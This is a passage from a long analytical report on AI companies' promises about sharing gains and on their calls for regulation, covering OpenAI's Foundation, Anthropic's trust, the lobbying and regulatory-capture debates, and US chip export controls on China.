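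The Foundation has so far given away very little of it. It granted about $41 million in 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation and the company, announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against AI's risks, but set no deadline. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Fortune (2026) reported that the money would go to health research and to reducing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), so it may well keep its March promise.

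Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, considers this too slow. In September it valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion and pointed out that a private foundation would have to distribute 5 percent a year, or about $10 billion. The Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, and it has reasons for starting slowly. Its wealth is tied up in a company that isn't publicly traded, and it hired its first full-time staff only in March. But the Foundation is late by its own leaders' timetable. Taylor had advertised the restructuring as a path to major resources "before AGI arrives", and Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

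### Who controls OpenAI now

The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the terms in a memorandum that OpenAI signed. The Foundation's special Class N shares give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and also a power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

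That last rule is the strongest, but it doesn't cover how gains are shared. When the directors decide what to charge for ChatGPT or what to do with profits, they may consider shareholders' interests. The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares, which would end most of these powers. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The notice allows time for a legal challenge but doesn't give the attorney general a veto over the change.

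Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was too strong even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023. His quick return does lend Weissman's view some support. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to new models. Nobody has reported a comparable case of the Foundation overruling the company about money.

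Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Christiano's appointment satisfied the memorandum about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year, calls this the bare minimum. It also criticizes Altman's personal stakes, worth more than $2 billion, in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI. These stakes don't show that any of the deals was bad for OpenAI or the Foundation, but they are a good reason to want more directors with no such interests.

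OpenAI seems to have lost its power to cancel its obligations to shareholders. All shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises and falls with the company's value, and the memorandum contains no right to cancel it. The Foundation can still halt a release, which may cost shareholders a great deal of money, but they would keep their shares.

A stock market listing will be the next test of Altman's promise about control. Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* that Altman had ruled out a listing that year, citing safety. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a listing. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and the first was due in late October 2026.

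No court has ruled on whether the restructuring betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk's lawsuit raised the question, but the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk had argued that the breach was complete only when Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps, according to the Daily Journal. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that the for-profit had existed since 2019. Musk's date is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own statements, because the company described the cap as existing in February 2023 and Altman called it "current" in May 2025.

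### From basic income to a "personal AGI"

The 2023 essay said only that OpenAI's structure would allow a basic-income experiment, which didn't commit OpenAI to running one. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman had helped to fund, was already running a large one that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years from 2020. A trial like this can show how people use cash, but it doesn't settle who would pay for a permanent scheme.

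Altman had answered that question in detail in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". He proposed that the United States tax large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares, and tax private land at the same rate. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment from the resulting fund. Altman was proposing a policy rather than making a promise, but readers could work out what it would cost OpenAI.

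By February 2025 he was much vaguer. In "Three Observations" he worried that AI might upset the balance of power between capital and labour, and said he was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power for using AI. He didn't say how large it would be or who would pay for it, and he thought making AI cheaper might work just as well. A compute budget is worth less than cash to someone struggling to pay rent, unless people are allowed to sell it.

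OpenAI's plan of June 2026 has more ambitious aims but no more mechanisms for achieving them. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", and wrote that everyone should have an opportunity for "a meaningful share" of the prosperity AI creates. They gave no price or date for the personal AGI, and named no tax, fund or shareholding that would provide the share of prosperity. In practice they were offering access to AI, which OpenAI would make abundant and affordable and people would gain by using. Access can be worth a lot, but OpenAI sets the price, and using a product gives a person no claim on the profits.

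Altman and Pachocki compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, and admitted that electricity's benefits had reached people unevenly. The comparison supports a stronger policy than theirs, because private utilities had found most farms too expensive to connect, and the government had to lend money to local cooperatives, from 1935 onwards, to bring power to many of them.

OpenAI has also suggested that AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake, about what the tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have collected from a company in two years. Not For Private Gain raises the question of where OpenAI's shares would come from. If the company issued new shares, every owner would lose a twentieth of their percentage, and the Foundation's 26 percent holding would shrink to 24.7 percent. If the shares came from the Foundation alone, its holding would fall to 21 percent and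 Microsoft would lose nothing. The public would then receive shares that a charity already held for the public's benefit.

The company's other ideas are for governments to carry out. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed policies for sharing prosperity and drew more than 400 responses. The company's public policy agenda lists "universal prosperity" as one of five principles. OpenAI (2026) presents this principle as a value rather than a promise, saying it wants "a future where everyone can have an excellent life".

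### Anthropic's trust and its founders' wealth

Anthropic never had a profit cap. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this legal form lets directors weigh that purpose against profit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue if the directors get the balance wrong. The same is true of OpenAI's new form, although its Foundation also answers to the attorneys general.

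Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors, and their number was designed to grow over time into a majority of the board. The Trust is a safeguard on how Anthropic makes decisions and does not distribute money.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made clear that the Trust shares power with the company's seven founders. Wise (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the founders together hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Trust still elects most of the directors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which would run Anthropic only once enough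 founders had left. For now, trusting Anthropic to share its gains mostly means trusting its founders.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing and a private sale alongside it raised about $117 billion. The new shareholders, who include some of Anthropic's suppliers, will expect a return. Zinner also mentions a public benefit fund and rightly asks who decides what it gives away.

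In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and that the company would match the shares its staff had pledged. This is more definite than anything in OpenAI's 2026 plan because it gives a percentage. But Amodei gave no deadline, the founders choose the recipients, and a personal pledge usually has no legal force. In the same essay he argued for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular. Such a tax would depend on legislators rather than the founders' generosity. It would also cost Anthropic money, so his support for it is some evidence of sincerity.

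Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the legal structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that all three ultimately resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI's safety committee has delayed releases and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos. But she is mostly right about who receives the profits. The one large exception is OpenAI's Foundation, which became rich through the same restructuring that removed the cap on investors' returns.

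### Microsoft, Nvidia and an outside comparison

Microsoft is an ordinary company and has never claimed to limit its shareholders' gains. Its leaders expect the benefits to spread as customers become more productive and people learn to use AI. In July 2025 Smith announced Microsoft Elevate, a programme to give schools, colleges and nonprofits more than $4 billion in cash and technology over five years, and to help 20 million people earn AI credentials within two years. In June 2026 Microsoft joined Amazon, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation in founding RAISE US, a nonprofit intended to help American workers adapt to AI.

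These promises are small compared with OpenAI's, but they are easier to check because Microsoft named the amounts and dates. They are less generous than they look, because donated cloud services cost Microsoft less than their list price, and people who train on its products may become customers. Microsoft alone also decides whether to renew the programme.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia offers countries economic growth. He has urged every country to build its own AI industry, which he calls "sovereign AI", so that it owns the systems trained on its language and culture. A country that does so may keep more of the income at home and depend less on American developers. But it first has to pay for data centres, which usually means buying Nvidia's chips, and US export rules limit which countries can buy the best ones. Huang's argument is also about sharing between countries. Each government would decide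 whether its citizens receive any of the money, and Nvidia has made no promises to those citizens.

Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, also relies on access, plus some help for people who live near data centres. He controls Meta through shares with extra votes, so he can change the terms of that access himself. His philanthropy is a useful precedent for the Anthropic founders' pledge. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99 percent of their Facebook shares during their lives, which left them decades to decide when to give and to whom.

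**Mechanisms for sharing the gains, as of early December 2026**

| Mechanism | Who can change it | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: profit cap | OpenAI's board, under review by two attorneys general | Abolished in October 2025 |
| OpenAI: Foundation's shares | Foundation's board; new share issues can dilute them | 26% at the restructuring, plus a warrant; worth close to $200 billion in September 2026 |
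| OpenAI: nonprofit control | Foundation's board, after notice to California's attorney general | In force; nine of eleven directors sit on both boards |
| OpenAI: power to cancel obligations to shareholders | Nobody, if it no longer exists | Absent from the 2025 memorandum |
| OpenAI: basic-income experiment | OpenAI | Mentioned as a possibility, never promised |
| OpenAI: "compute budget" | Nobody yet | An idea without an amount or a funder |
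| OpenAI: "personal AGI" for everyone | OpenAI | A goal without a price or date |
| OpenAI: 5% government stake in AI companies | The companies and the US government | A proposal; source of OpenAI's shares unclear |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders and employees together can overrule it | Elects most directors; distributes no money |
| Anthropic: founders' pledge of 80% | Each founder | No deadline |
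| Microsoft: skills and access programmes | Microsoft | Five-year programme announced in 2025 |
| Nvidia: national AI industries | Governments that buy, Nvidia, and US export officials | Sales, with no promise to share |

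## Checking the calls for government regulation

Legislators sometimes write the kind of law an AI company has asked for. The company then has to support the bill, oppose it or stay silent, and a reader can learn more from that choice than from the original request. The request is not a promise, and it comes with no mechanism that a reader could inspect, such as the one OpenAI set up for sharing its profits.

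### How to test a request to be regulated

Readers can check a call for regulation by first working out whom the proposed rule would bind, what it would require them to do and who could stop them if they didn't comply. They can then find the closest bill and compare the proposal with what the company told legislators about that bill.

An objection to one clause of a bill is weak evidence that a company didn't mean its call for regulation, because laws are hard to draft well. A company that rejects a whole bill should be able to name a version it would accept, and readers can check later whether it supported that version when someone proposed it. Companies most often object that Congress, not a state, should make the rules. That is reasonable, since fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, but a company that makes this objection should support a federal bill of similar strength.

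The timing of a company's support also matters. A company risks least when it asks for a law that no legislature is close to passing, so support in the final weeks before a vote is better evidence of sincerity than support at a first hearing.

### The proposals of 2023

Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* recounts that on 16 May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a new agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. SecurityWeek reported that the agency would block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves onto outside computers. Senator Dick Durbin couldn't remember when companies had last pleaded with Congress to regulate them, according to The Decoder. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing,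 called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs". OpenAI gained this goodwill before any regulation could burden it.

Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two colleagues, went further and proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how developers released them. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make it law. But the scheme would apply only above a high threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits, because OpenAI considered the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies. The authority would therefore not have regulated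 any company in May 2023, including OpenAI.

Microsoft endorsed Altman's proposal for a licensing agency on 25 May and added details. In the blueprint, Smith proposed that developers of "highly capable" models notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks, let internal and external experts test the model, and keep monitoring it after release. The operators of the data centres that run such models would need licences too, with conditions on cybersecurity and physical security. Developers would have to use a licensed data centre, but could build their own. These rules would have applied to OpenAI as a developer and to Microsoft as a cloud company.

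In July, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee the tests, and that they cover biological, cyber and radiological threats first. He based his case for urgency on the pace of progress. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates, as he recommended, gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. Amodei also told the senators that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. The other 2023 proposals were less frank about how the rules might hurt the company proposing them.

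Nvidia wanted much less regulation. In *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (2023), Dally favoured licences for AI services in fields such as medicine, driving and banking, where the law already required them. The burden would have fallen on Nvidia's customers. He thought existing law was enough for the thousands of startups developing models. He granted that frontier models might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, but dismissed uncontrollable AGI as "science fiction". His written statement said that high-risk services "should" be subject to licensing, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025) records him saying at the hearing that they "could" be, "when necessary".

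| Proposal | Main requirement | Whom it would have bound | Whom it would have spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 16 May | Licence from a new US agency | Developers above an unspecified level of capability | Smaller developers |
| OpenAI, 22 May | International inspection and audits | Developers of future systems beyond any that existed | Everyone building models at the time |
| Microsoft, 25 May | Licences for models and data centres | OpenAI and its main rivals; Microsoft and other cloud companies | Most businesses using AI |
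| Anthropic, 25 July | Passing safety tests before release | Developers of new and more powerful models, including Anthropic | Businesses using models that had passed |
| Nvidia, 12 September | Licences for high-risk uses | Hospitals, banks, carmakers and other users | Chipmakers and most model developers |

Microsoft soon had a concrete proposal to support, when Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for a law with a licensing regime, an independent oversight body and liability for AI companies whose products cause harm. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) backed the licensing regime and the oversight body. He also agreed that Congress should replace Section 230, the law that shields online companies from liability for what their users post, with rules better suited to AI. This counts in Microsoft's favour because the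 framework closely matched its own blueprint and would have exposed it to lawsuits. But the framework was an outline, and Congress never turned it into law.

### Europe's AI Act and California's SB 1047

When Altman was asking for regulation in Washington, European officials already had a white paper from OpenAI in which it asked for lighter rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, June 2023) revealed documents showing that the company had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that the law should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk", a label that brings duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter rules, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023), and several of OpenAI's suggestions were included in the text that the European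 Parliament approved.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* quotes OpenAI's reply that European policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022, and that the law and the technology had changed a good deal since. The dates partly support OpenAI, because it sent its comments before it released ChatGPT. The comments also fit its public proposal, which exempted systems like GPT-3. Still, the Act's duties were far lighter than a licence, and in May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with them. He withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI was consistent only in wanting strict rules for future models and few for the ones it was selling.

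California's SB 1047 was a harder test, because it concerned future models. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used an enormous amount of computation. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* explains that developers would have had to be able to shut a model down, take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. Those that failed to do so would have faced civil penalties. The bill did not require a licence, so it was less strict than the regulation Altman had called for in 2023.

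OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill in a letter to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, while restating its support for federal regulation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of China, and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). In a letter quoted in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*, two former OpenAI employees wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

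Anthropic had specific objections and won several amendments, including the removal of a planned state body to oversee AI models. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. He still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting requirements, Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic acted more consistently with its public statements than OpenAI did, but it too wanted less from an actual bill than it had called for earlier. In 2023 Amodei had wanted models to pass an official test before release. A year later he gave lukewarm support to a bill that had no such test and that his company had helped weaken. Microsoft and Nvidia published no comparable case for or against the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

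### The reversal of 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee alongside Smith. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", which he said would slow innovation. Both men had endorsed a form of prior approval two years earlier. Fortune (2025) called Altman's testimony "worlds away" from his first appearance.

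The change looks a little less complete in the hearing transcript. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarized Altman as rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release, but Cruz had asked about government approval. Altman's explanation was mostly about data, chips and products, not safety tests. Elsewhere in the hearing, he agreed that rules should depend on risk and denied that self-regulation was sufficient. When asked whether NIST needed to set standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", while Smith said yes.

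Altman said he still thought some policy was good, but "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that it could go too far. This may well be sincere, but he didn't describe what he had learned or explain what was wrong with the agency he had proposed. Political conditions had changed too. Donald Trump had returned to the White House promising to remove obstacles to AI, and a company building data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars needed the administration's goodwill.

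OpenAI's main argument against SB 1047 was that Congress should make the rules. By that reasoning, it should have promoted a strong federal law in 2025. But that March it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers, which would have replaced binding rules with optional ones.

The House of Representatives went further in May and passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. Lobbyists for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta reportedly urged senators to keep it. Amodei publicly opposed it, calling ten years far too long for such a fast-moving technology, and proposed a federal transparency standard for frontier developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Huang warned that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt, and Trump signed an executive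 order intended to curb state AI laws.

California had meanwhile passed a milder successor to SB 1047. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI didn't, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted federal or European arrangements. Anthropic's endorsement is useful evidence but weaker than it looks, because the company said that the bill would formalize practices it already followed. Such a law would require little change from Anthropic and may oblige its competitors to catch up.

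### Lobbying and election money

Federal disclosures show that the younger companies quickly increased their spending on lobbying. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $280,000 in 2023, $720,000 in 2024 and slightly more than OpenAI in 2025. Microsoft has long spent around $10 million a year on lobbying, which covers many subjects besides AI. Nvidia reported $640,000 in 2024 and several times as much in 2025, when it was fighting over limits on chip exports.

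These totals don't show what a company asked for. They count money spent for or against a testing law the same way, and the federal figures leave out state lobbying and most of what trade associations do for their members. Election spending is often easier to interpret because political groups have to choose between candidates.

The largest such group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and raised about $125 million that year. It favors a single, light national framework over state laws. Its main backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who co-wrote the company's 2023 plan for an international authority with two colleagues. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. The money was their own, and OpenAI told its staff that the company would not contribute to such groups. Brockman's spending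 is separate from OpenAI's, but it still seems relevant that the company's second most prominent leader spends tens of millions of dollars on AI policy.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards on AI. Soon afterwards, a group connected with Public First Action paid for advertisements supporting Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary, while Leading the Future paid for advertisements against him. Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored a law on frontier models similar to California's.

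Anthropic's $20 million donation is consistent with its public requests. It also put the company at risk, because Anthropic was opposing the White House's policy on state laws while the government was both a customer and a potential regulator. That makes the donation stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay. But a company that spends money to elect the people who will regulate it is seeking influence over them, whatever its motives. Altman, Microsoft and Nvidia also sought favour, more conventionally, by donating to Trump's inaugural fund in early 2025.

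### Three plans and two interventions in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the leaders of the main frontier laboratories were asking for regulation again. Axios compared the plans of Amodei, Hassabis and Altman. All three wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, citing the danger that such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. All three also wanted the United States to lead, but they disagreed about who should have final authority.

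Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines may fly them. From its first day, the federal agency he proposes could block the release of an AI model. This is close to what he asked for in 2023, but with a stronger regulator than NIST, which sets standards and cannot ban anything.

Hassabis prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Its members pay for it and a government agency supervises it. His AI standards body would begin with voluntary reviews before release, and passing one could later become a condition of entering the market. Such a body could pay enough to attract good engineers and could start work quickly. But it would depend on money from the companies it judged, and during the voluntary stage a developer in a hurry could skip the review.

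In 2023 OpenAI described an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, that could inspect any sufficiently powerful project. Altman drew on the IAEA again in the *Financial Times* in 2026, but proposed a forum led by the United States that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Members would comply to keep their access to frontier models and markets, a means of enforcement that OpenAI's earlier plan lacked. This would also make access to American products, including OpenAI's, the reward for complying. Because governments would have to negotiate the forum first, a company could support it for years without facing a binding rule.

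The US government acted without waiting for any of these bodies. In an executive order on 2 June, it asked companies to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release. The period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar non-US nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all users.

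On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available by the next day. During the same weeks OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. Chatham House criticized the policy as volatile and noted that it had also cut off allies. The European Union had won access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days.

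These interventions changed how much a company gives up by calling for regulation. In 2023, a company that asked for a licensing agency was offering to give up some of its freedom. By July 2026, officials could stop a release without published criteria or a settled procedure, so an agency with clear rules might leave a developer better off. Support for such an agency is therefore weaker evidence that a company is making a sacrifice than it was in 2023, though the agency may be better policy. The interventions also show a risk in Amodei's plan. An agency that can block a model on safety grounds could also block one for political reasons, unless the law states the grounds and lets the developer appeal to a court.

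### The regulatory-capture objection

Many critics think the companies want rules because rules would protect them from competition. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

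The economic argument that regulation can favor large companies is sound. If a safety review costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the review, while a startup with $50 million would spend 20%. The large company loses money on the review but still gains if the startup gives up. It may also gain if the rules resemble what it already does. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, from December 2023, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2023) offered the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as a "prototype and test case" for regulation. A law based on that policy would suit Anthropic better than a rival with different methods.

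Defenders reply that the rules would apply only to the largest developers, so the cost of a review couldn't ruin an exempt startup. OpenAI's 2023 plan exempted everyone below its threshold, SB 1047 applied only to very expensive models, and SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer as long as the threshold continues to separate startups from the largest developers, which a threshold based on computation alone will not do.

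Amodei's figures from 2023 show why. Suppose a law covers any model trained with an amount of computation that costs $100 million today. If chips double in speed every two years and their price stays the same, that computation will cost $12.5 million in six years, and the law will reach much smaller firms. If training methods also become twice as efficient every year, a developer will need only an eighth of the computation after three years to build an equally capable model, and the law will no longer cover it. Smith recognized the problem in the blueprint and recommended moving to a threshold based on capabilities, though these are harder to define. SB 1047 added a cost test to protect small firms, but such an exemption can leave a gap in safety because, as Newsom said in his veto, smaller models might be just as dangerous as expensive ones.

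Another reply is that regulation would also hurt the companies whose leaders propose it. In 2023 Amodei accepted a possible slowdown, and the suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed how a blocked release can hurt a company that sells access to its models. But capture depends on whether the rules hurt competitors more. A better test is whether a company supports rules that would hurt it more than its competitors. Liability for harm comes close to being such a rule for a company with many customers, since it would have the most to lose in court.

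Supporters outside the industry are harder to dismiss as self-interested. On behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of technology, Aguirre (2023) "implored" Congress in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* to regulate advanced AI immediately. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the companies, testified beside Altman and asked for safety reviews like those for new drugs. Neither had a model to protect from competition. Their support shows there is an honest case for such rules, but it doesn't reveal the companies' motives. Economists call this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers profited from.

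The companies' conduct since 2023 only partly fits the capture theory. If OpenAI had wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, it should have kept asking for them. Instead it opposed a bill that applied only to the largest developers, and Altman called prior approval disastrous when a powerful senator gave him the chance to defend it. It looks more as though OpenAI found regulation attractive while it was distant, although Altman may have changed his mind for the reason he gave. Microsoft's retreat from licensing raises the same doubt. Nvidia had less to retreat from because it never asked for rules that would bind chipmakers.

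The theory fits Anthropic better, because Anthropic has kept asking for rules and has spent money to get them. But a sincere company would have done the same, so its persistence doesn't show which explanation is right. The details of the laws a company supports can be better evidence. A company seeking protection from competitors would want high fixed fees, tests modelled on its own methods and a regulator staffed by its former employees. A company mainly worried about safety should be willing to accept free reviews for small developers, tests designed by outsiders and published results, even when its own model fails.

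## Checking statements on China, chip exports and military use

A leader who asks for safety tests is asking for a rule that would bind his own company, but the policies he supports in the national interest usually burden someone else. Huang argues that America gains when Nvidia sells chips to China. Amodei wants those sales blocked for America's benefit, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. Altman has urged the United States to build far more data centres, which OpenAI badly needs.

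When an argument suits the leader making it, it is weak evidence of what that leader believes, though it can still be correct. Readers will learn more by picking out the claims that events can test, and by looking for times when following a company's stated principle would have lost the company money.

### What the export controls restrict

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The rules also cover Nvidia chips manufactured in Taiwan, because American technology goes into them. The main measure is "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Since October 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have required a licence. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations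 per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800.

After each rule, Nvidia designed a weaker chip that complied. The last of these, the H20, scores under 2,400. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales too in April 2025, but later allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. At the end of that year, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200 if the government received 25 percent. Huang told members of Congress in December 2026 that he had offered 15 percent after Trump first demanded 50, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

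Until recently, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it couldn't legally buy. Senator Tim Scott complained that developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to Chinese-owned companies. That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres already supplying that much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception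 for American companies operating there.

An agency can reverse such rules quickly, as happened with the H20. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wants Congress to write export controls into the year-end defence bill, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026).

### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia's annual reports give its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for the years around the main rule changes. The last row of the table covers only chips sold under licence in a single quarter.

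| Period | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% | No controls on AI chips |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% | First controls, October 2022 |
| Year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% | Tighter controls, October 2023 |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% | H20 still allowed |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2% | H200 allowed under licence |

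The annual figures include chips for video games and are sorted by where Nvidia sent the bill, not where the chips ended up. By these figures, Nvidia's Chinese revenue nearly tripled in the two years after the first controls, but China's share of the total fell because sales elsewhere grew much faster. The main loss came in April 2025, when the ban on the H20 led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

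The H200 licences did little to repair this. The Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 of the chips, but Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China when the first ones shipped in August 2026, as Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in a quarter and stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who was briefly running the company, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

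Huang told Congress that the Chinese market Nvidia has left is worth about $100 billion a year. That is nearly six times what Nvidia earned there in the best year in the table, so it is an estimate of what all suppliers might sell, not of what Nvidia lost because of the controls. He also called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us", which describes Nvidia's interest more frankly than his public arguments usually do.

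### Huang's case against the controls

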